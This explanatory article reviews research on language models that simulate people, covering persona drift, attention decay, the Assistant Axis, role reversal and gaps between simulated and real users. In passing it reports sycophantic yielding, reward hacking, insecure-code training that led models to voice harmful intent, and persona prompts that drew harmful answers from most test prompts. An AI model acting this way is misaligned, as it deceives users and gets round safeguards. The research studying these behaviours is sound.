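# Simulated people trained with reward models: why they react out of character and how far this can be prevented

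## Simulated people and what it means to react out of character

A simulated person is a language model, together with its prompt and any memory, that produces the words and actions of one human being in an artificial setting. Social scientists use simulated respondents, who cost little and answer at once, in surveys and experiments. Game designers want characters who can hold unscripted conversations. *PICon* (2026), which presents a method for cross-examining simulated people, lists other uses already in practice: doctor-patient simulation, commercial chats with invented characters, and product tests with synthetic users. AI developers also want simulated patients and pupils, who can supply the many conversations needed to train and test chatbots for therapy or tutoring.

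In all these settings, the simulated person sometimes reacts out of character, meaning that the reaction contradicts the person's description or would be very unlikely from the person or group portrayed. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives two typical cases: a patient with depression who becomes cheerful after a single exchange, and a high-school pupil who suddenly reasons and talks like a postgraduate. Developers try to prevent this with better prompts, and some train the model with a reward based on how well it plays the person.

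### How a language model comes to play someone

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write a reply, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can produce different replies.

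The probabilities come from pre-training. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. Most of that text has a speaker, and a good guess about the speaker makes the next word easier to predict. A letter that begins shyly, for example, will probably go on shyly. Many researchers therefore suspect that pre-training teaches a model to imitate characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes one version of this idea, in which a model first learns to simulate all sorts of characters and later training brings out and refines one of them.

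That later training is called post-training. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the default character of chat models, it may include supervised fine-tuning (further training to reproduce example conversations), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of the model's conduct. This produces the assistant persona, the helpful, polite character that a chat model has by default. So a developer who wants a model to play a shy baker usually starts with one that has already been thoroughly trained to play a different character.

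A persona is a written description of the traits, history, beliefs and circumstances of the person the model is asked to play. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how many social scientists give the model only an age, a gender and a level of education. Others give it one real person's survey answers and interview transcripts, which makes the simulated person a digital twin. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes each inhabitant of its artificial town, Smallville, in a paragraph. One of them, John Lin, keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people, lives with his wife and son, and knows some neighbours well and others only by name.

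Park and colleagues stored each phrase of that paragraph as a memory, and everything that John Lin later did or noticed joined the same list. The list soon outgrows any prompt. Before each step, therefore, the software picks out some memories by a score, the sum of three parts that it scales to run from 0 to 1:

- Recency falls by half a percent for every hour of game time since the software last used the memory.
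- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model itself assigns. Cleaning up a room got a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory lies in meaning to the present situation.

The model also receives its description of the surroundings as sentences. When a user changed the status of a stove in the town to "burning", the woman cooking on it turned it off and started making breakfast again.

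The persona, retrieved memories and description of the surroundings form one text, which the model continues. A simulated person's character can reside only in that text and in the model's parameters. The most common errors that Park and colleagues found are consistent with this. Sometimes the software failed to retrieve the relevant memory, sometimes the model added invented events to a memory, and sometimes a villager spoke far too formally, which Park and colleagues thought probably came from post-training.

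### Training with a reward

Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changes them most directly. The developer supplies replies that the person gave, or should give, and the model learns to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such replies. The model repeatedly acts and receives a numerical score, called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring acts more probable and low-scoring acts less probable. In the experiments of Abdulhai and colleagues, an act is one whole utterance by the simulated person, the model has the entire conversation so far as input, and the reward lies between 0 and 1.

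Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever raises the score, which may not be what the developer wanted. If a score for shyness depends mostly on hesitation, for example, the model may learn to put an "um" into every line, which raises the score without making the simulated person any shyer. Raising a score without improving the quality it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

Two kinds of scorer do most of the work, and they are easy to confuse.

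Developers train a reward model to score replies. Usually they show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model until its scores agree with the choices. Commonly, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of A minus the score of B. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 percent. The reward model therefore learns its standard from the comparisons. If the people who made them liked warm, fluent answers, a simulated baker who mumbles will score badly, and to change this the developer has to collect new comparisons and train the reward model again.

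An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to score something. Abdulhai and colleagues give theirs a new line and a reference, such as the persona or an earlier line, and the judge returns 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. No human has to label anything during training, and the developer can change the standard by rewriting the instruction. The weakness is that the judge has the habits of a language model. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) review 35 studies that simulate social life with language models. They object that asking one such model whether another is realistic is circular, and they point to evidence that these judges favour their own output.

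### Consistency, believability and fidelity

Researchers mean at least three different things when they call a simulated person authentic, and a score for one can rise while another falls.

Consistency means that a simulated person's behaviour agrees with their persona and with what they said before. It is attractive as a reward because checking it requires only the text. A consistent person can still act differently in different situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which is about giving models a character from the start of their training, describes someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends. Their values stay the same while their manner changes, so predicting their behaviour requires both the persona and the situation. Consistency is also limited as evidence that a simulation is realistic. A model can stick to its persona in every line and still behave unlike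 any real person, which is why Larooij and Törnberg count tests of internal consistency as checks that the simulation works as designed, not as checks against the real world.

Believability is how lifelike observers find the behaviour, whether or not it matches any real person. Park and colleagues take the notion from the "illusion of life" of animated film characters. It is by far the most common test. In the review by Larooij and Törnberg, 15 of the 35 studies rely on subjective judgements alone, and 22 use them as their main test. But when researchers compare measurements of simulated and human conversations, the simulated replies turn out longer, more polite and more articulate, and the likeness is often much weaker than believability ratings suggest. Believability also depends heavily on who the observers are. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes interviews with teachers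 who had tutored simulated pupils. The teachers complained that all the pupils used the same complex language, whatever their supposed level, and hardly responded emotionally.

Fidelity is agreement with what real people say and do in the same situation. For one individual, it is measured against that individual's own answers, but people don't always give the same answers twice. In a study that Hullman and colleagues discuss, researchers built digital twins from interviews with about 1,000 people and had the same people answer a set of survey questions twice, two weeks apart. The twins were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing the original answers. If a person repeats 80 percent of her answers after two weeks, a twin that matches 68 percent of her original answers scores 85 percent (68 divided by 80), although it is wrong on nearly a third of the questions.

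A digital twin can also give a convincing answer that is false. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, a journalist asks a twin of himself, built from a two-hour interview, for an embarrassing memory. The twin describes losing his balance while dancing at a college party and falling onto a table of snacks, but this never happened.

*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) defines fidelity for a population as the extent to which a model reproduces that population's response distribution. If 60 percent of a town would vote yes and 40 percent no, a thousand simulated townspeople who all vote yes are a bad simulation, even though each of them votes as most real people would. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of 20 datasets from surveys and behavioural research, compares models' response distributions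 with those of real people. The models came closest on stated opinions and did worse on choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas. This suggests that reactions may also be hard to simulate, since a reaction is closer to a choice than to an opinion.

### The baker whose shop burned down

The standards can give different results, as an invented case shows. Marta is 54, has run a bakery in a small town for twenty-two years and gets up at three every morning. She is shy, speaks little and hates being looked at. She never married and lives alone. At ten one evening, a neighbour knocks and tells her that her shop has burned down and that nobody was inside.

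Imagine also that somebody has recorded how several hundred real shopkeepers responded to such news. Most of them asked something practical or turned to their husband or wife. Quite a few thanked the messenger and shut the door. A handful made a dry joke, and hardly anyone wept in front of the messenger.

Now take three replies from the simulated Marta:

- "My husband keeps the insurance papers. I'll wake him." This sounds like a real person, and real shopkeepers often react this way. But Marta has no husband. The reply fails on consistency alone, and an observer who hadn't read the persona would notice nothing.
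- "Thank you for telling me. Good night." A shy woman of few words might well leave it at that, and many of the real shopkeepers did. Observers who read the transcript, however, take it for the stock politeness of a machine. The reply fails on believability alone.
- She covers her face and sobs: "Please don't tell anyone. I can't have them all looking at me." The reply grows straight out of the persona, and observers find it moving. Almost no real shopkeeper behaved like this, so it fails on fidelity alone.

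The sobbing is the reaction to worry about. A writer would have her sob, and a reward based only on whether a reply suits a shy person and sounds alive would push the model towards it.

In a fourth possible reply, Marta looks at the neighbour for a while and says, "Then I needn't get up at three tomorrow." Nobody would have predicted this, but it is in character. It contradicts nothing in the persona and, if anything, takes the early mornings more seriously than the other replies do. Observers may be startled and still recognise a person, and a handful of the real shopkeepers also joked. The reply would be inauthentic if such jokes occurred at the wrong rate. If three in a hundred real shopkeepers make one, about three in a hundred simulated shopkeepers should too. A simulation is wrong if sixty in a hundred joke or if nobody ever does, but you couldn't detect either fault from a single transcript.

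Some people go further and argue that human behaviour varies so much with chance and unrepeatable circumstances that a simulation has no right answer to match. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), a position paper, replies that a simulation has to be faithful to the patterns researchers observe in real people, not to a single true answer. This reply works well for populations, where the variety is itself something to measure, but less well for Marta alone. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling*, an earlier version of their review, concede that it is often unclear which action would be correct for a given profile, and that one would have to compare the simulated person with the individual it portrays in the same situation. Most personas don't portray a real individual, and for most real individuals there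 is no record of what they did in that situation.

How much this matters depends on the use. A Marta who sobs is probably acceptable in a game if the players like her. She is not acceptable to a researcher who wants to know how shopkeepers take bad news, or to a developer whose counselling chatbot will learn from her what grief looks like. But training needs a score for every reply. A judge can compare any number of replies with a persona, and a reward model can stand in for observers. Records of what real people did in the same situation are much harder to get. A model might therefore learn never to contradict its persona and still sob where real shopkeepers shut the door. So the question is whether training can keep a simulated person in character, and by which standard.

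## Why language models fall out of the roles they are given

Chat models fall out of character even before anyone trains them with rewards to play a person. Any such training has to counteract this tendency, and a badly chosen reward could reinforce it.

### The default character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call their account of post-training the persona selection model. On this account, every training example is evidence about who is speaking. When a developer trains a model to give a certain answer, the training favours the sort of character who would give it, along with that character's other traits. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then also expressed a desire to harm people. The wider change disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing bad code on request reveals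 little about the writer.

Traits that post-training reinforces in the assistant may spread to other characters the model simulates. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose the assistant's next task. Heads meant a harmless puzzle about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the user stated the result. A fair coin should come up tails half the time, but the model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and with "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, some with the two tasks swapped, it leaned towards the result that the assistant would prefer. Before post-training, the same model stayed near even odds.

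One proposed explanation is "persona leakage", in which post-training strengthens the assistant's traits in everything the model writes, perhaps in every character it plays. Another is that the network itself has acquired the preferences. Under either explanation, what a model writes as someone else can reflect the assistant's preferences.

Lu and colleagues looked for the default character inside the network. As a model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. These activations define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers told each of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, from lawyers to ghosts. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts. An LLM judge removed the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the researchers averaged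 the activations of the rest to get a point for each character.

They then computed the direction along which these points differ most. In all three models, bards, ghosts and other theatrical figures were at one end and consultants, reviewers and evaluators were at the other, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' end. The Assistant Axis is a closely related direction, calculated by subtracting the average activations over all fully played roles from the average activations of the default assistant. A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

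Shifting the activations along the axis also changes what the model writes. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a shift away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Even larger shifts tended to make the models write mystical, poetic prose, so moving a model away from the assistant doesn't by itself make it a believable economist.

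Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user, to see which conversations move a model along the axis. The models stayed near the assistant's end when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

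They also tested a method they call activation capping, which keeps a model's position along the axis from falling below a chosen minimum, τ. If h is the list of activations at some point in the network and v is the direction of the axis, the position is ⟨h, v⟩, and the software replaces h with h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0). This adds just enough of v to raise the position to τ when it is below the minimum, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. Capping cut harmful answers to prompts that misuse role-play by nearly 60 percent, without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

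These experiments mostly concern an assistant that stops behaving like one, whereas the developer of a simulated baker worries that the baker will start behaving like an assistant. A model that has left the assistant's region could be playing the shy baker Marta or any other character. Capping would probably make the model play Marta less well, because it would keep her close to the consultants.

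The most direct evidence that models slip back into the assistant role comes from a single conversation, in which Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a broker who deals in inside information. Questions about the broker's invented past moved the model further from the assistant, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough of these requests, the model was within the assistant's normal range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier questions of that kind. Lu and colleagues describe an "Assistant attractor". If the pattern is general, a simulated person's stability depends a good deal on what people ask. Marta, a simulated baker, should be more likely to stay in character when talking about her mother than when explaining how to keep a sourdough starter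 alive, because a baker and an assistant would explain that in much the same way.

### Fading over a conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to always reply in French or to play a certain character. Afterwards, the researchers returned to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a small program to score whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds.

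One explanation is based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the network gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A persona usually comes at the beginning, so its share of the total tends to shrink as the conversation grows. If all the weights were equal, a 200-token persona would get 20 percent of the total when the whole text was 1,000 tokens long and 5 percent at 4,000.

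Li and colleagues measured the share of attention going to the instruction in a smaller Llama 2 model. It stayed almost level while the model wrote its own reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, once the partner had spoken. They call this attention decay. They had observed only that it occurs together with drift, so they present it as a hypothesis about the cause. In their tests, a method that boosts attention to the instruction did better than two alternatives, which gives the hypothesis some support.

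Newer models drift too. In September 2026, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reported conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a pupil with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four LLM judges rated every stretch of four turns on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. With no reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, half of them spoken by the pupil. A real pupil's score might also fall, since the pupil has no reason to describe the same lost homework twice, and the study had no human comparison. But a fall of almost three quarters is hard to explain by that alone.

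Simple forgetting doesn't explain all the evidence. Members of the same team had found earlier that models still give answers that fit the persona when asked about it directly, even as the behaviour fades from free conversation. The models evidently still have access to the description but no longer act on it unprompted.

Length alone is also not enough to cause drift. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied the assistant's own persona in long programming sessions. They interrupted copies of a real session with questions such as which programming language the model likes best, and asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length. One model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the real session. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 3-point scale of assistant-like manner after the real session than after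 the filler. The gap often appeared at the first measurement and didn't keep growing. This is again drift away from the assistant, but it suggests that the content of a conversation can displace a character quite early, before the persona has become a tiny part of the text.

### Yielding to the other speaker

Li and colleagues also found that, over the rounds, a chatbot paired with a copy of itself lost its own instruction and gradually took on its partner's. For example, a copy told to answer in French might become joyful if its partner had been told to be joyful about everything. A simulated patient who is meant to be withdrawn could become warm in the same way when talking to a warm therapist, simply because the therapist's warm words make up more and more of the text that the model continues.

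Chat models also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and telling them what they would like to hear. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites research which found that training with rewards favours socially desirable replies, and that a longer history with a user can increase agreement. This would explain why the depressed patient simulated by Abdulhai and colleagues cheers up after one exchange. When a therapist suggests a daily walk, a sycophantic model replies that this sounds wonderful and already helps, while a real patient might say that she hasn't left the house since Sunday. The explanation is plausible, but the study of the ADHD pupils offers it only as a hypothesis.

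Yielding to a conversation partner can look like slipping back into the assistant, since the assistant is agreeable too, but it can also move the model away from the assistant. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, a user insists that Qwen is conscious. Qwen hedges at first, as an assistant would, but the user keeps pushing and Qwen ends up calling the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. By giving in, Qwen moved far from the assistant's manner. A correction that only kept a simulated patient away from that manner would therefore not stop this kind of yielding.

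Sometimes the simulated person switches entirely to the conversation partner's role. This role reversal mostly affects user simulators. For example, a simulated customer who should be complaining about a broken kettle starts to offer help with it. The usual setup makes this more likely because the other party's words appear where a user's messages normally go, and the model writes the customer's lines in the assistant's position, where post-training has taught it to help.

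Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ISE*, needed simulated users for more than 20,000 conversations with an agent that operates a computer. To prevent role reversal, they used a "perspective lock", an instruction to supply information rather than ask for it. They then searched 202,997 of the simulated users' messages for 23 phrases typical of an assistant, such as "I'd be happy to", and only 40 contained any of them. However, they ran no comparison without the lock, so it is unclear how much the lock contributed to this low rate. The search would also miss a simulated user who avoids the stock phrases but is still far too obliging, a fault researchers often find when they compare simulated users with real ones.

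### Knowledge the person could not have

Giving a model a persona doesn't remove what it learned in training. If the persona places Marta in the autumn of 2019, the model's parameters still hold information about 2020, so her answer to a question about her plans for the spring may reflect events that haven't happened yet. The character may also use facts from the prompt that she shouldn't know. If a developer writes in the scene description that faulty wiring started a fire, Marta may mention the wiring before anyone has told her about it.

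To play someone who knows less than it does, the model has to work out what that person wouldn't know and then make a less informed answer more probable than the correct one, which is roughly the opposite of what post-training rewards. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author. When a character in a story claims that water boils at 50 degrees, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know any better. A simulated pupil's mistakes have to be intended, and they have to be ones that a pupil of that age would make.

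Models seem to be poor at this. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes a large study from 2025 by Ming Li and colleagues, in which models did well on test questions even with explicit instructions to play struggling pupils. A tutor who practises on such a pupil never meets the errors that the exercise exists to provide. (Digital twins that answer more rationally than their originals have a related fault.)

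Marks and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case that suggests how training a model to appear ignorant could go wrong unnoticed. A model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Both would give the same answer to a direct question, but they would probably respond differently to an indirect one. A lying Alice still knows who won and might reveal it, while a switch to Bob could change the speaker's other knowledge in the middle of a conversation.

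### Selfish and deceitful people

Many of the people worth simulating lack the trustworthiness that assistants are designed to have. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 model versions to continue scenes from a collection drawn largely from fiction. The models played 800 characters in four groups of 200: moral paragons, good people with flaws, egoists and villains. The prompt described the model as an expert actor, making clear that this was a performance.

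LLM raters then listed every inconsistency with the character and graded each from 1 to 5. The final score was 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T, where D is the sum of these grades, M is the largest grade and T is the number of the character's turns. The formula adds points for turns because longer performances have more chances for error. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

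Most of the drop in score, 0.43 points, comes between flawed characters and egoists, while the step from egoist to villain adds only 0.09. The result is relevant well beyond fiction because simulated populations contain few sadists but plenty of people who put themselves first, such as a customer who lies about how a kettle broke.

The models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a fairy queen tries to charm her way into the tower of a suspicious king. When Claude Opus 4.1 plays both roles, she insults him openly and he threatens to send her back in pieces. When GLM-4.6, the model that played villains best, plays them, the two trade smiles and veiled provocations. The models had little trouble with a few openly violent characters, such as Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, who was among the villains with the smallest deductions. However, the two villains with the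 largest deductions were also violent.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Their ranking is consistent with this, as models with a strong reputation for safety did relatively badly, but they didn't compare any model with itself before safety training. The figures for single traits fit the explanation less well. Loyal paragons received slightly higher average penalties than cruel villains (3.43 against 3.33), although nothing in safety training discourages loyalty. The raters were also language models, with the weaknesses of any LLM judge.

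Experiments by Lu and colleagues supply some of the missing causal evidence. They told Llama to be a violent eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt harmful businesses. It suggested vandalism and cyber attacks. When they kept the same prompt but shifted the model's activations towards the assistant persona, it recommended boycotts and reports to the regulator instead.

Outright refusal is easier to notice than such softening, but it is less common than one might expect, at least in those three models. When given personas chosen for their willingness to comply, the models produced harmful answers to between 65 and 89 percent of the test prompts, compared with less than 5 percent without a persona.

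### What reminders can do

Repeating the persona is the obvious remedy if it loses influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested this in 1,200 conversations with the simulated ADHD pupils, 200 for each of six conditions. In some conditions, the software inserted only two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, while in others it repeated the whole persona. The software did this either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or only when the symptom score had moved more than about four points from its value in the first four turns.

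In the last condition, a separate model compared the pupil's current score on each symptom with the initial score and wrote a new instruction of two to four sentences. If the pupil had become too calm, for example, the instruction might be to show more restlessness in the situation being discussed. Every insertion applied to only one reply and was then removed from the conversation.

| What the software inserted | When | Typical number of insertions | Score at start | Score at end | Decline slower by |
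|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | After drift | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | After drift | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column compares the rate of decline after turn 8, the earliest point at which an insertion could have any effect. Without reminders, the score fell by about 2.4 points per four turns from then on, which implies that roughly 8 of the 20 lost points were lost before turn 8.

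Waiting for drift before inserting a reminder, instead of following a fixed schedule, made no reliable difference. The content of the insertion mattered more, though repeating the whole persona was only modestly better than inserting the short reminder. For pupils with moderate symptoms, the short reminder was not significantly better than inserting nothing. The effect also wore off fast. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over the stretches that followed a repetition of the persona and fell by 5.2 over the others, which include the steep early fall. Five repetitions helped only slightly more than three.

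The tailored instruction looks far better, which suggests that the model needs help turning a description into behaviour and that repetition alone doesn't provide it. But the 87 percent result probably overstates the benefit. Each instruction was written from the same 18 symptoms that the judges then scored, so it may have revealed the scoring criteria to the model. This condition also differed from the others in several ways, including the use of an extra model that could see the recent conversation.

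Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange into their programming sessions, with a reminder of the assistant's identity and an example of the right sort of answer. Nearly all the models they measured returned to the assistant's manner, and the effect didn't detectably fade in the stretches they tested. Control exchanges suggested that the interruption itself caused part of the effect. The contrast with the experiment above is only suggestive, because the two used different measures, but it is what one would expect if the assistant is the character these models return to most easily.

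Prompts have so far done little for the other faults. Yi and colleagues tried addressing the model either as the character or as someone playing the character, but the scores for egoists and villains hardly changed. Letting the model reason before it answered lowered them slightly. When a model plays a pupil, a user can prompt it to leave out what the pupil hasn't learned, but the model still has to work out by itself which mistakes the pupil would make.

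Even a reminder that worked perfectly would only keep the simulated person consistent. The ADHD experiment used the model's own performance in the first four turns as the standard for each pupil, so if that performance was a caricature, a successful correction would preserve it for the rest of the conversation.

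## Comparing simulated people with real ones

Only a comparison with real people can show whether a simulated person is a caricature. Researchers cannot subject real people to disasters such as a bakery fire to study their reactions, but they can easily have people talk to a chatbot. Most of the evidence therefore concerns user simulators, the simulated people who play the human side of a conversation with an AI system.

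### People in place of the simulator

τ-bench is a test of customer-service agents, AI systems that talk to a customer and can change orders or bookings in a database. Normally, a language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, for example to return an air purifier. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people in the United States, who received the same instructions and talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants covered all 165 tasks. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer, four of which other teams had fine-tuned to behave like users or to sound human.

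The User-Sim Index summarises how closely simulated customers resemble real ones as a number from 0 to 100, the plain average of six parts. Four parts concern behaviour: communication style, the amount of information given at once, clarification, and reactions to errors. For each of these, a program counts simple features, such as the share of the customer's turns that contain "please", "thanks" or "sorry". If M is the model's value and H the human value, the feature scores 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H). GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0 percent of its turns and people did so in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. GPT-4o kept 1.0 percent of its turns to three words or fewer and people kept 29.0 percent of theirs that short, which gives about 7.

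The fifth part compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers on tasks of similar difficulty. For the sixth, a language model rates the conversations using the survey that the human customers filled in, and the score is lower the more its ratings differ from the customers'.

| Part of the index | People compared with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
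| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 46.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 44.9 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators, and most of its shortfall came from style and ratings. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, although OpenAI's tended to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. The four fine-tuned models scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

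The simulators were wordier and more uniformly polite than real people. When asked for a name and ZIP code, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". In the same task, GPT-4o wrote, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight.

They also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers before the agent had asked, while people typically opened with little more than a request for help. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6 percent of its turns, twice the human rate, even where its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B, one of the fine-tuned simulators, hardly hedged and sounded certain ten times as often as people did.

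When something went wrong, the simulators rarely pushed back. In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human customer answered "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip. (The counts behind this part of the index cover all turns, whether or not the agent had just made an error, so they support the examples only loosely.)

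Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent of those with a simulated customer. GPT-5.1 also overrated how human the agent seemed. On a scale of "no", "partially" and "yes", its answers averaged 1.11 steps higher than those of the people who had talked to the agent, though it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had been completed. The program that checks the database also often disagreed with customers, who considered 70.6 percent of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes.

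The true gap may be larger. The participants were acting too, and someone who has been told to want a refund has little reason to get angry. GPT-5 screened the human conversations for good role-play, and the researchers kept only those that passed. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject blunt or erratic people, the human conversations used for comparison are more polite and consistent than those of real customers.

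### From averages to distributions

Most of the index compares averages, which can agree even when the populations differ. If half of the real customers thank the agent in every turn and the other half never do, a simulator whose customers all thank the agent in every second turn gets a perfect score for politeness.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared whole distributions for 24 simulators. Their real conversations came from WildChat, a large collection of people's chats with a chatbot, and concerned either coding or writing. The method has five steps:

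1. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each real conversation. The simulator receives this goal and holds its own conversation with an assistant.
2. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, reacted to answers and gave background information.
3. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together.
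4. A clustering program sorts the real and simulated conversations into 500 groups with similar behaviour.
5. The researchers calculate what share of the real conversations and what share of the simulated ones fall into each group, then measure how far the shares differ.

As a check on the groups, 15 people saw sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. They picked the odd one out 86.7 percent of the time.

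An invented shop with only three types of customer shows how the last step works:

| Type of customer | Real share (P) | Simulated share (Q) | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a few words | 50% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Explains everything at once | 30% | 85% | −0.31 |
| Objects when the agent makes a mistake | 20% | 5% | 0.28 |

The last column adds up to 0.77, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the shares are equal and grows most when the simulator underproduces something real people often do, here the short answers. Swapping P and Q gives the backward divergence, which is 0.65 here and grows most when the simulator overproduces something real people rarely do. The forward divergence becomes infinite if the simulator never produces one of the types, so researchers often also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q with the average of the two. It is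 0.17 here, out of a maximum of about 0.69. The total variation distance is easier to picture, as it is the share of simulated customers who would have to change type for the populations to match. Here it is 55 percent.

As with the shopkeepers' jokes, each conversation can be plausible even though the proportions across them are wrong. An agent tested on these simulated customers meets one who objects in one conversation out of twenty, instead of one out of five.

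Mehri and colleagues found large gaps of this sort. When they compared real users with other real users who had similar goals, the Jensen–Shannon score was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator for coding, scored 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. These values aren't comparable with those of the invented shop because they are based on 500 groups instead of three types. For coding, users in the groups dominated by real people were terse and businesslike and gave orders, while the groups dominated by Gemini were full of effusive thanks, greetings and farewells.

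In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found much the same in 1,000 real conversations from 16 fields. People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also expressed joy more often and disclosed more about their relationships and plans.

Mixing simulators helps a little. When Mehri and colleagues drew each coding conversation at random from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, the score fell from 0.246 to 0.226. But many simulators behave similarly, so mixing them can't correct the faults they share. For the same reason, agreement among several simulators is weak evidence that a result would hold for people.

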